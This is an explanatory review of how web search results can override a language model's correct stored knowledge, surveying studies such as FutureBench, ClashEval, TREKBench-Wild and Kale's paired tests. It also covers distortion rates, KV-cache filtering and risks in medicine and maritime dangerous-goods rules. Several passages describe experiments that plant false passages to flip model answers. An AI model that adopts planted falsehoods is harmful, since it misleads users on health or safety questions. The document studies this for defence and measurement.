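# Search-induced distortion: when web content overrides what a language model knows, and how filtering at the cache tries to prevent it

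## What does it mean for a web page to override what a model knows?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, using billions of numbers, called weights, that its developers set during training. Many commercial models can also search the web before they answer. Search gives them facts newer or rarer than those in the training data, and in most tests it makes their answers more accurate. But a model that answers a question correctly from its training can read an outdated, irrelevant or fabricated page and then answer the same question wrongly. That change is search-induced distortion, a descriptive label rather than an established term. Researchers describe the same event in several other ways.

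In *FutureBench*, a test of how models handle text that contradicts what they know, Lai and Huang (2026) asked OpenAI's model o4-mini whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US Department of Health and Human Services. With nothing to read, the model correctly answered Xavier Becerra. They then added a false passage, written like a news report, that named Julián Castro as the nominee, and told the model to check the passage's reliability and either answer from it or abstain. The model answered Castro. When told instead to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to settle any conflict by giving the answer it believed correct, the model read the same passage and answered Becerra. The false passage had therefore not erased the correct answer, and whether the model gave that answer depended on what else was in the input.

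Another model, Gemini-3-Flash, wrote the passage Lai and Huang used. In live use, the text comes from a web search, and *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) describes the usual loop. The model writes one or more queries, and a search engine returns a ranked list of results, each with a title, an address and a snippet (the short summary under the link). The software adds these results to the model's input. The model may then search again before writing an answer from everything it has accumulated.

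In *Look It Up*, a study of the search tools built into commercial models, Kale (2026) describes a model that was asked who was president of Mozambique in 1996. The model sent a sensible query, "Mozambique president in 1996", but based its answer on a June 1975 New York Times article about the country's first president, Samora Machel. It answered Machel, who had been dead for ten years; the president in 1996 was Joaquim Chissano. The article may have been accurate, but it was twenty-one years too old for the question, so Kale classes the case as a failure of source quality. He does not report whether the model would have named Chissano without searching, so the case shows how a search can lead to a wrong answer but does not prove that the article overrode what the model knew.

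### What the model knows and what it reads

Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights (also called parameters) alone. Retrieved context is text that a search or database lookup places in the model's input, and answering with the help of that text is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), points out that RAG leaves the weights unchanged. A model with an outdated fact in its weights still has it after reading a current page, so the two compete to influence the answer each time the question comes up.

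The word "knowledge" overstates what a model's weights hold. A model usually counts as knowing a fact if it answers correctly with no text to consult, and models often fail this test. Without search, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly answered 41 percent of Kale's 783 factual questions, although all of them concerned facts from before its training data ended.

"Trusted knowledge" has two different meanings in discussions of filtering. It can mean parametric knowledge, on questions where an operator has reason to think the model is reliable by itself. It can also mean documents that somebody has vetted and placed in the input. For example, a hospital might supply its own drug guideline and also let the model search the web. *Careful Queries, Credible Results* (2025) contrasts retrieval from a trusted, static local collection with retrieval from the open web, which contains misinformation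 and low-quality content. *Do Large Language Models Need a Content Delivery Network?* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2024) reports that businesses often want to specify which documents, or which parts of a document, a model should or should not use for a given query.

An operator can do that with documents because they are separate texts with a known origin, but nobody can do it with the weights, where facts have no label or identifiable location. The hospital's guideline is retrieved context, just as an anonymous blog post is. A method that makes a model discount everything in its input would therefore protect trusted knowledge in the weights but discard trusted documents such as the guideline.

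### Three kinds of conflict

Xu and colleagues divide knowledge conflicts into three kinds, according to where the contradicting information sits.

*Context-memory conflict* is a contradiction between a model's input and what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) uses a very simple example from earlier work, a prompt that states "The capital of Poland is London" and then asks what the capital of Poland is. Xu and colleagues give two main causes of such conflicts. One is misinformation in the text, whether planted or accidental. The other is time, since the weights stay fixed while the world changes, and in that case the page may well be the better source. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of the men's football World Cup. A model whose training ended before the 2026 final will have Argentina as world champions,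 and a page reporting that Spain beat Argentina in that final should override it.

*Inter-context conflict* is a contradiction between parts of the input. For example, a search for whether a rule is in force may return older articles that say it is and articles written after a change that say it isn't. The example is from a prompt for classifying conflicts, which *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) takes from Cattan and colleagues. Their scheme has a separate class for differences of opinion or research findings, in which no result has to be wrong. Disagreement among search results is therefore weak evidence by itself that any of them is wrong.

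*Intra-memory conflict* is inconsistency within a model's own weights. A model might give one founding year for a company when asked directly and imply another when asked the company's age. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces this mainly to contradictory statements in the training data. Intra-memory conflict also makes it harder to establish what a model knew before it searched, because a single correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge if the answer depends on how the question is worded. Lai and Huang use one answer per question as their reference, which keeps the test easy to repeat. Other researchers ask the same question in several paraphrases and check how consistent the answers are.

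Search-induced distortion is one outcome of the first kind of conflict. It occurs when a model that could answer correctly from its weights gives a wrong answer because of a web page. Lai and Huang use the term "knowledge override" for a similar pattern, in which a model answers correctly on its own and then adopts a false account. The other kinds of conflict are often present too. A search normally returns several results, some of them correct, and a model with low confidence in a fact is presumably more likely to follow a bad page. A page can also cause distortion without contradicting the right answer. The Mozambique article, for example, is about the president in 1975 and is compatible with any answer about 1996.

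In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a keynote on her group's research, Augenstein (2025) reports that knowledge conflicts are rare in text retrieved for real claims, and that artificial datasets exaggerate their impact. Most experiments on conflict use artificial text so that the experimenter knows exactly which statement is false. This makes them poor evidence of how often a model will encounter contradictions, though they are good evidence of how it responds to them.

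### Counting distortions and corrections

Measuring distortion requires two answers to each question, one without search and one with it. Kale collected such pairs. The counts below are for Claude Haiku 4.5 and cover the 681 of 783 questions on which the model searched when given the option.

| | Right with search | Wrong with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without search** | 210 | 33 |
| **Wrong without search** | 295 | 143 |

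The model answered 243 questions correctly without search, then got 33 of them wrong with it. That share, 13.6 percent, is the *distortion rate*. It answered 438 questions wrongly without search, then got 295 of them right with it. That share, 67.4 percent, is the *correction rate*.

Search raised the number of right answers on these questions from 243 to 505, or from 36 to 74 percent, so it was clearly worth using. But it also made about one in seven of the model's originally correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy doesn't show this loss. Even if search had made all 243 originally correct answers wrong, its 295 corrections would still have left the model with a higher score than before.

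The error rate also depends heavily on the denominator. Kale describes errors caused by retrieval as relatively rare, which is true as a share of all 681 questions, at just under 5 percent. For someone who asks a question the model could have answered unaided, the relevant figure is 13.6 percent. Kale's category of "harmful retrieval" also includes the 143 questions the model got wrong both with and without retrieval, where the page failed to help but did not override a correct answer.

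The balance between the two rates depends on how much the model knows to begin with. Write *p* for accuracy without search, *d* for the distortion rate and *c* for the correction rate. Then

accuracy with search = *p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*c*,

and search helps overall only if (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than *pd*. With Haiku's two rates the break-even point is a *p* of about 83 percent. A model that knew 90 percent of the answers and had the same rates would fall to about 85 percent with search switched on. That is arithmetic and not a forecast, since a model that knows more may also be harder to mislead, and the questions it still gets wrong may be the ones that search cannot fix. But it does explain why distortion deserves more attention as models improve. There are more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair.

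A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions even without the web, so some of the 33 may be due to chance. Running the no-search condition twice would show how many. Without that check, the distortion rate may include answers that changed for reasons other than a page. The rates also describe only the occasions on which a model searches, since a page can't distort an answer given without a search, and how often models search varies a good deal. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026), GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on only 2 of 200 questions with widely known answers, whereas Haiku searched on 87 percent of Kale's questions about old facts.

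### What the model holds while it reads

Some of the methods for preventing distortion work inside the model, and they need a little more vocabulary.

A model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's *hidden state*. At first, the hidden state represents little more than the word itself. By the later layers, it also reflects the surrounding text and associations from the model's weights. For example, the hidden state at "Mozambique" may then contain information about the country's presidents, even though no president appears in the question.

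Information moves from one token to another through *attention heads*, of which each layer has many. For each token, a head computes three vectors from the hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query *q* with the key *k* of each token so far, turns the results into shares that add up to one, and takes a mixture of the values *v* in those proportions:

output = Σⱼ *a*ⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ/√*n*) / Σₘ exp(*q*·*k*ₘ/√*n*)

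and *n* is the length of the key vectors. If the model is about to write a name and a head gives a large share to the tokens of "Samora Machel" in a retrieved article, that name gains influence over the answer. Because the shares add up to one, a head that can no longer draw on the article must draw more on something else.

Keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in memory, in the *KV cache*, instead of recomputing them for every new token. The model fills the cache in a first pass over the whole input, called *prefill*, then adds entries for each token it writes. Cheng and colleagues estimate that a model with 34 billion parameters needs 64 gigabytes of memory to cache about 160,000 tokens, or roughly 400 kilobytes per token. They are mainly interested in speed, since with a saved cache the model doesn't have to process the same document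 twice. They also note that editing a stored cache could improve the answers without changing the model or the prompt. Cache-level filtering relies on this possibility. It masks, deletes or alters the entries of suspect text so that the text has less influence on the answer.

The cache holds what the model has read and written in the current exchange. The model uses its weights to compute every cache entry, but they are stored separately and don't change when the cache does. A filter that deletes the 1975 article's entries can therefore protect the model's knowledge of Mozambique by removing text that competes with it, but it can't add to that knowledge. If the weights never contained Chissano's name, the model still has to guess, abstain or search again. Entries from vetted documents sit in the same cache as those from web pages, so a filter has to keep the vetted entries while removing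 the web entries.

Deleting the article's cache entries may also come too late to remove its influence. In a model that processes text from left to right, any token after the article could attend to it during prefill, including the question's tokens if the question comes last. The hidden states of these later tokens, and so their keys and values, may already carry part of the article's content. Those keys and values stay in the cache after the article's entries are deleted.

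## How often does web search make a right answer wrong, in general and in high-stakes uses?

In August 2026, Kale tested four models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI. Each model could search at most twice per question. The table gives the paired counts for each model on the questions where it chose to search.

| Model | Right without search | Of these, wrong with search | Distortion rate | Wrong without search | Of these, right with search | Correction rate |
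|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 237 | 22 | 9.3% | 418 | 309 | 73.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 244 | 26 | 10.7% | 363 | 246 | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 230 | 28 | 12.2% | 372 | 262 | 70.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 243 | 33 | 13.6% | 438 | 295 | 67.4% |

By these counts, search made between one in eleven and one in seven of the models' right answers wrong. The ranking of the four models means little, because each distortion rate is based on about 240 questions and has a sampling error of roughly four percentage points either way.

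Three of the four rows also conflict with other figures in the same paper. Kale reports that GPT-5 answered 75.5 percent of all 783 questions correctly without search. That leaves about 192 wrong answers, yet the table lists 418 on the searched questions alone. Sonnet's figures have the same problem, and GPT-5-mini has too few right answers with search to match its reported accuracy. Only Haiku's figures are consistent, so its 13.6 percent is the most reliable of the four rates.

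Kale concludes that the benefit of search consistently exceeds the risk and that search is "generally safe to invoke". Each model gained at least about nine right answers for every one it lost. He considers failure to find the answer the larger problem.

The favourable ratio depends partly on the models deciding when to search. Haiku answered 102 questions without searching and got about 80 right. On the questions where it did search, it had known only 36 percent of the answers. An assistant that always searched would also put the better-known answers at risk, with fewer mistakes among them to correct.

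Accuracy also fell as the number of searches rose. When Haiku had the option to search, it was right on 79 percent of the questions it answered without searching, 78 percent of those with one search and 35 percent of those with two. Kale takes this as a sign that unnecessary retrieval can do harm. But a model probably searches again when the first search has failed, so the two-search group would contain more hard questions even if no page misled the model. The paired answers are much better evidence of distortion than this comparison.

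Users get little warning when search has gone wrong. Kale asked the models to state their confidence in each answer as a number between 0 and 1, then measured the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The gap grew for all four models, which became overconfident once they could search. For Haiku it rose from 0.14 without search to 0.26 with it.

### The same model with different search tools

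Kale tested each model with its maker's own search tool, while *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested each model with different search tools. Its test set, TREKBench-Wild, has 144 questions from three older collections. All are about facts that change within days or weeks, and many need several steps of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of right answers for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and for Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with openly available weights. Tavily is a commercial search service.

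| Search tool | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 16.7 |
| DuckDuckGo | 36.1 | 31.9 |
| Tavily | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Claude's web search | 43.1 | 47.2 |
| OpenAI's web search | 70.1 | 42.4 |

OpenAI's tool raised GPT-5.4's score by more than 21 points. With any of the other three tools, GPT-5.4 scored lower than it did without search.

These totals set a minimum for the distortion rate but don't give the rate itself. GPT-5.4 answered 70 of the 144 questions correctly without search and 52 with DuckDuckGo. The difference of 18 equals the right answers lost minus the wrong answers corrected, so at least 18 of the original 70 were lost. That is a distortion rate of at least 26 percent, about twice Haiku's. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 16 percent with Tavily and 11 percent with Claude's tool. It gives no useful minimum for OpenAI's tool, because a net gain of 31 is compatible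 with anywhere from 0 to 43 losses.

Some of those 18 answers may have changed by chance, and in other cases the model may have given up after a fruitless search without believing a false page. At least 18 right answers were lost, but distortion may therefore account for fewer than 18. Most of the losses were among the 31 questions from InfoDeepSeek, a collection designed for multi-step searching, on which GPT-5.4 went from 17 right answers to 5 with DuckDuckGo.

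Every tool helped Qwen, which had only 24 right answers that search could make wrong. With Claude's search, it scored higher than GPT-5.4, although it had started 32 points behind. A model that gets more answers right without search has more that a poor search can make wrong, as the break-even arithmetic for search predicts.

It is less clear why GPT-5.4 did so much better with OpenAI's tool. If the tool returned better pages, Qwen should have gained from it too, but Qwen scored only two points higher with it than with Tavily. GPT-5.4 may be better suited to its maker's tool than to the others. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Qwen couldn't use OpenAI's search directly. Hu and colleagues had another model run the searches and pass back a list of results, which may have left out useful material.

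A model's built-in search tool is not always the best choice either. Kale also wrote 288 questions whose answers had changed after the models' training ended, and compared each built-in tool with a simple alternative, in which the model summarised the titles and snippets of the top two Google results and answered from the summary. GPT-5 scored 71.4 percent with its built-in search and 90.9 percent with the Google summary, and the other three models gained between 19 and 25 points. Because the models' training data predated the right answers, there was almost no correct knowledge for a web page to distort, so the gap measures how well each method found and used new information.

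### Missing the evidence, or having it and going wrong

Comparing a pair of answers shows that a right answer was lost, but not why. Hu and colleagues built TREKTrace, a procedure that looks for the cause of a wrong answer in two stages. The first checks whether the search returned the information needed to answer. If it didn't, a second model judges whether the queries were poor or whether reasonable queries returned the wrong pages.

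The second stage runs the model again without live search. It first receives only the pages known to contain the answer. If it still fails, it has misread the evidence, for example by misreading a table. If it succeeds, it tries again with everything the original search returned, plus the correct pages if the search had missed them. If it fails this time, the other pages caused the error, which Hu and colleagues label "distraction". The procedure's classifications agreed closely with human reviewers' judgments. The researchers also set aside cases where no part of the system was at fault, such as questions whose official answer was out of date.

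They applied it to the wrong answers of the two best systems, GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, both with search. Of GPT-5.4's wrong answers, 89 percent involved an error in handling the evidence and 28 percent involved missing evidence. For Gemini, the shares were 100 and 23 percent. The shares overlap because one answer can fail in both ways. Distraction was the main error in handling the evidence.

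Kale found nearly the reverse. Two annotators sorted a sample of wrong answers by cause. For Haiku's wrong answers to questions about old facts, they blamed poor queries for 58 percent, poor sources for 28 percent and misuse of good evidence for only 15 percent. Part of the disagreement comes from the questions, since Kale's each concern a single fixed fact, while TREKBench-Wild's often require the model to work out which of several versions is current. The categories also differ. Kale's annotators gave each failure one cause and counted an outdated page as a poor source, but TREKTrace would count it as a distraction if it misled a model that could answer from the correct pages alone. Kale also notes that built-in search tools hide which results a model combined, so his annotators had less information.

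Neither method alone isolates distortion. Kale's pairs identify the right answers that a model lost when it used search, but the annotators grouped those with answers the model never had. TREKTrace can show that conflicting pages caused an error, but it doesn't test whether the model would have been right without any pages. Running TREKTrace only on questions that a model answers correctly without search could show when conflicting pages made a right answer wrong.

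Pages can distract a model without being false. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini a fixed set of documents for each question in place of live search. With only the correct pages, it answered 70.8 percent of the questions correctly. Adding real but outdated pages lowered the score to 64.6 percent, and adding a mixture of outdated pages and pages on a slightly different subject lowered it to 55.6 percent. One of the questions is about the record for Album of the Year wins, which Tom Coyne and Serban Ghenea once shared. A newer page that names Taylor Swift as the artist with the most wins can be accurate and still mislead, because it ranks only performing artists. Planted falsehoods lowered the score further, to 43.1 percent.

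### When the right answer is that there isn't one

Search can also lead a model to answer a question when it should decline or ask what the user means. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, assembled 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. The other half are about things nobody knows yet ("Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?"), rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential ("What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state).

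Nine models answered questions with and without search, using a copy of Wikipedia as the source. With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but the share of correct abstentions on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7 to 47.7 percent. These are changes of 13 and 7 percentage points, which Xie and colleagues report relative to the starting values, as a gain of 24.0 percent and a loss of 12.8 percent.

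With Wikipedia as the source, much of the loss came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which went from 60.8 to 27.5 percent correct abstentions. Most of the other eight models declined only a little. The eight lost about 2.5 points on average, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly.

The live web had a larger effect. Xie and colleagues tested six of the models, excluding Hermes, with several sources. Their scores give an average abstention rate of about 52 percent without search, 50 percent with current Wikipedia and 46.5 percent with web search. Web search gave the highest accuracy on answerable questions, but it also reduced abstention the most on unanswerable ones. Xie and colleagues suggest that the web's mixed signals make it harder for a model to recognise that a question can't be answered.

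The content of the results partly explains this. A language model sorted the retrieved documents into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Models correctly abstained 16 to 20 percent of the time when a search returned only the first type, and about 90 percent of the time or more when it returned only the second. But the second type made up only 13 to 22 percent of the documents retrieved. People seldom publish pages saying that something is unknown, so a search for the winner of the 2030 World Cup will return plenty about football but little to indicate that the tournament hasn't happened yet.

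Some of the lost abstentions can be recovered without changing the pages. When Xie and colleagues told the six models that declining was an acceptable response, correct abstentions rose from 50.2 to 60.2 percent, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1.5 points. This suggests that the models had often answered as if they had to.

### Questions that people actually ask

Researchers tend to pick questions that models find hard, which leaves search a lot of room to help. In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) instead used questions that people had typed into chatbots. They scored the answers to factual questions with Loki, an automated fact-checker that splits an answer into claims, searches Google for evidence and judges each claim against that evidence.

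On a scale from 0 to 1, search raised GPT-5.4's average score from 0.890 to 0.896 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's from 0.867 to 0.916, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.878 to 0.852. Only Gemini's gain was statistically significant. The significance test was for improvement only, so it could not show whether Claude's decline was more than chance.

The small changes make sense if the models already knew most of what people asked. At Haiku's rates from Kale's experiment, search stops improving accuracy overall once a model knows about 83 percent of the answers, and all three models scored above that before they searched. The comparison is loose because Loki scores claims and Kale scored whole answers, but it helps explain why search looks so much better on Kale's questions than on everyday ones.

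Ceron and colleagues published only averages, so an unchanged average could mean either that search changed nothing or that it did as much harm as good. Loki gets its evidence from the web, which is a weakness here because it may rate a false claim as true if many pages repeat it.

Ceron and colleagues trained classifiers on their labelled examples and used them to classify 1.8 million prompts. About 40 percent were requests for information, and more than a third of those touched on subjects where a wrong answer could do harm, such as health, money, law or personal safety. Health alone made up 9 percent of the requests.

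### Medicine

In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results, were giving people misleading health information. Ceron and colleagues cite the report and mention queries about cancer, liver function tests and mental health. The report documents harmful advice in a widely used search product, but not necessarily distortion, because a misleading summary can come from a bad page, a poor reading of a good page or a mistake in the model's weights. Telling these causes apart would require asking the same model the same question without the pages.

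Medical researchers have designed comparisons of roughly that kind, which show how to measure distortion where a wrong answer is dangerous. For *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, practising neurologists wrote 130 questions from 13 clinical guidelines and put each question to seven models four times. Repeating questions shows how often an answer changes when no page is involved, a check missing from Kale's paired counts. Two blinded raters graded each answer as correct, inaccurate or wrong. The "inaccurate" grade is useful because a page can make medical advice worse without reversing it, for example by leading the model to omit a condition on when a treatment is suitable.

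*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* compares each model's answers to 50 clinical questions with and without text retrieved from guidelines. Guidelines are vetted documents that an operator would want the model to follow, so the results provide little evidence about the open web. Fifty questions is also a small sample for measuring distortion. If a model answered 30 correctly without retrieval, and retrieval made a tenth of those answers wrong, the entire effect would be three questions.

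### Dangerous goods at sea

Shipping firms must follow the International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code, which governs how they pack, label and load hazardous cargo. Mistakes can cause fires, explosions or toxic leaks that a crew far from port can do little about. Thomas, Shum and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,678 questions about the Code for *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026). Most of the team work for NCB Hazcheck, which runs training courses on the subject.

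Without search, the models' knowledge varied widely by task. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, scored 95.8 percent on multiple-choice questions, against an estimated 83.8 percent for people who had just taken the company's course. It scored 86.0 percent on questions that required a written answer and 89.6 percent on looking up entries in the Code's list of more than 3,000 substances. But it correctly identified which section of the Code contained the answer to a question only 36.8 percent of the time.

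Accuracy on the lookup questions varied just as widely. On average, the models correctly answered 80.5 percent of questions about whether a substance counts as a marine pollutant, but only 18.4 percent of those about its segregation group, which helps determine which cargoes it must be kept away from. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered every question about marine pollutants and the main hazard class, but 51.5 percent of those about stowage codes, which set conditions such as keeping a cargo away from heat or living quarters.

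Whether a search is worthwhile therefore depends on the entry. Where Gemini already gets every answer right, a search can only introduce errors. On stowage codes, Gemini has almost as many wrong answers that a search could correct as right answers that it could spoil. Thomas and colleagues single out structured lookups with web search as a task where models may be useful, but warn that models remain unreliable on the operational rules and that a trained person must check the result against the Code. A page can state the value that a lookup needs. Deciding where to put a container usually means combining several entries with exceptions from elsewhere in the Code, and a model can find every relevant page and still combine them wrongly.

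Even a page that states the value correctly may be out of date. The Code changes every two years, and the current version became compulsory in January 2026. The next version can be used voluntarily from January 2027, and both will be valid that year. A page written under an earlier version may give an outdated packing instruction, which Thomas and colleagues list among the errors that could be catastrophic at sea.

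An early mistake also affects later stages of transport. Whoever packs a container decides which substances go in it together, and that decision constrains the terminal, the loading crew and the ship. An unweighted average score doesn't reflect this, because it counts a wrong segregation group and a wrong label equally. Thomas and colleagues had experts weight the subjects by danger, and they argue that a model with a good overall score may still fail consistently where failure is most serious.

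NCB Hazcheck says it is receiving more requests to check answers from AI systems. Thomas and colleagues add that AI-written guidance with factual errors is already circulating in the industry's professional forums. Where those forums are public, a search tool can retrieve the errors when a model looks up a rule.

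## When page and memory disagree, what decides which one the model follows?

Live search shows how often a right answer turns wrong, but seldom which feature of a page was responsible. To find that out, researchers write or alter the text themselves. In the standard experiment, they give a model a text that contradicts its unaided answer, and count how often it keeps that answer, adopts the text's answer or gives a third. Several papers condense the counts into a *memorization ratio*,

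*M* = *m* / (*m* + *c*),

where *m* is how often the model gives its own answer and *c* is how often it gives the text's. The ratio leaves out third answers, which are usually wrong too. It also takes no account of whether the model chose well. A high ratio is good when the text is false and bad when the text would have corrected a mistake.

### Two early results that seemed to conflict

In 2021 researchers worried mainly that models ignored what they read. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) trained versions of T5, an early Google language model, to answer questions from a passage, then replaced the answer in each passage with another name of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917, but when asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model answered Germany. A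 model trained on real search queries gave the original answer in up to 20 percent of cases, and one trained on questions about news articles gave it in up to 75 percent. This share rose with the size of the model.

Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found nearly the opposite. They asked eight models factual questions and had each model write background information supporting its answer. To make sure the answer was stable, they showed the model its own text and dropped the question if its answer changed. They also had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. When this passage was the only evidence they were given, the models usually adopted its answer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, puts the rate at about 96 percent.

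The quality of the contrary text explains much of the difference. Xie, Zhang and colleagues also tried swapped names on their own models, and the models again tended to keep their first answers, despite instructions to use the text. One altered passage called London the capital of the USA but also mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington. A name swap leaves the rest of the passage consistent with the original answer, while a passage written from scratch contains no such clues. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) cites a similar finding by Kortukov and colleagues, who used real documents. In their study, models were more likely to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the text.

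Fluent writing may not be necessary, though. In Jeripity Venkata's own tests, a bare sentence such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter" changed answers about as reliably as the fluent passages had. Like the fluent passages, the bare sentence contained nothing to support the original answer.

Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters and found that replacing a one-sentence falsehood with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the false answer, by a median of 19 percentage points. In Pythia, an older family of research models, irrelevant text had a comparable effect. Placing 128 tokens about plant cells between the falsehood and the question raised one Pythia model's share of false answers from 29 to 93 percent. In newer families the irrelevant text had mixed effects and sometimes made false answers much rarer, so length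 alone can't explain why fluent passages increased false answers in every model.

The 96 percent figure is not a distortion rate, because Xie, Zhang and colleagues kept questions that the models had first answered wrongly, and the contrary passage was correct on some of those. For example, one model named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the contrary passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

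### ClashEval: how wrong the page is, and how sure the model is

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) distinguished the two possible mistakes: following a false text and rejecting a true one. They assembled more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, recent news, Olympic records, and years, names and places from Wikipedia, each with a document that contained the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents, multiplying doses, records and figures in the news by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moving years by up to a century. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green became Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

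All figures in the table are percentages. The first three columns of figures cover cases in which the model was right by itself and the document was wrong. The last column covers the reverse.

| Model | Kept its right answer | Adopted the document's wrong answer | Gave another answer | Adopted the document's right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5 | 31.3 | 10.2 | 90.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6 | 40.1 | 16.3 | 88.1 |
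| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8 | 49.0 | 12.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 60.8 | 6.5 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 84.1 |
| Llama-3 | 20.8 | 52.9 | 26.3 | 79.3 |

If third answers count as wrong, GPT-4o lost 67 percent of its right answers and Claude Opus lost 42 percent. Those rates are several times those Kale found with live search, because every document in these cases contained an error. Wu and colleagues warn that their rates don't describe ordinary use.

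Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections almost equally well, but GPT-4o adopted false answers about twice as often. One model can therefore resist false text better than another without learning less from true text. Elsewhere, the paper gives the rate at which GPT-4o followed false documents as 30.4 percent instead of 60.8. For all six models, the lower figure is about half the higher one, apparently because it is calculated over the cases with true documents as well as those with false ones.

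The models adopted an altered answer less often the further it was from the truth. On that trend, they are more likely to adopt a dose that is 20 percent too high than one that is ten times too high. Small errors like this, or like last year's record, are also harder for a reader to notice.

Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that a model assigned to the tokens of its unaided answer, which they could obtain for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. A ten-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of following the document by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. But confidence is only a rough guide to knowledge. Llama-3 had an average confidence of 73 percent but answered only 23 percent of the questions correctly without a document.

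The measure still helped improve the answers. Wu and colleagues generated one answer with the document and one without it, ranked each answer's confidence against that of other answers of the same type, and kept the higher-ranked one. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent. The model followed about a third as many false documents as before, but rejected four times as many true ones.

### Have newer models become more resistant?

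The ClashEval models date from 2024 or earlier, and Jeripity Venkata tested five later ones on 450 questions, most of them about films, books and other creative works. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed a false sentence in three conditions. In the first, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In the second, the model answered the question, and then a "new source" contradicted its answer later in the conversation. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the instructions told it to answer from its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors.

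| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 50.6 |

Newer models are thus no less likely to follow a lone false statement. But these percentages include questions the models couldn't answer by themselves, which made up between 38 and 60 percent. In one variant of the experiment, Jeripity Venkata reminded each model in a single message of its earlier answer, then gave the false sentence and repeated the question. GPT-5.5 then gave the false answer to 98 percent of the 279 questions it had answered correctly without help. Llama did so on 57 percent of the questions it had known.

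Those rates are probably much higher than a web page would produce. The prompt was little more than an assertion followed by a question about it, so a model may have treated the assertion as something the user wanted it to assume. In ClashEval, the false statement was inside a longer document. Nobody appears to have run the ClashEval questions on the 2026 models, so the two sets of results don't establish a trend.

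The effect of instructions has changed more clearly. The three commercial models followed the false sentence almost every time by default, and about one time in ten or less when told to use their own knowledge. The two open-weight models, DeepSeek and Llama, followed that instruction much less reliably. All five followed the false sentence essentially every time when told to use only the document.

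### A framework for predicting the outcome

Jeripity Venkata combines these results with earlier ones into a framework covering three situations. When a model reads a single text and nothing has prompted its own answer, the quality of the text should decide whether the model follows it. When the model's own answer is already part of the conversation, how well it knows the fact should decide. When the task specifies which source to use, the task should override both factors.

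The second prediction was fairly accurate. Jeripity Venkata used monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate how often each fact's subject had appeared in training data. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 95 percent of questions about the most obscure subjects and 71 percent of those about the best known. Claude's rates were almost identical to GPT-5.5's. Llama's fell from 85 to 54 percent, while Gemini's hardly changed. The paper's discussion of safety gives 94.6 percent as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its results section gives that figure for obscure ones.

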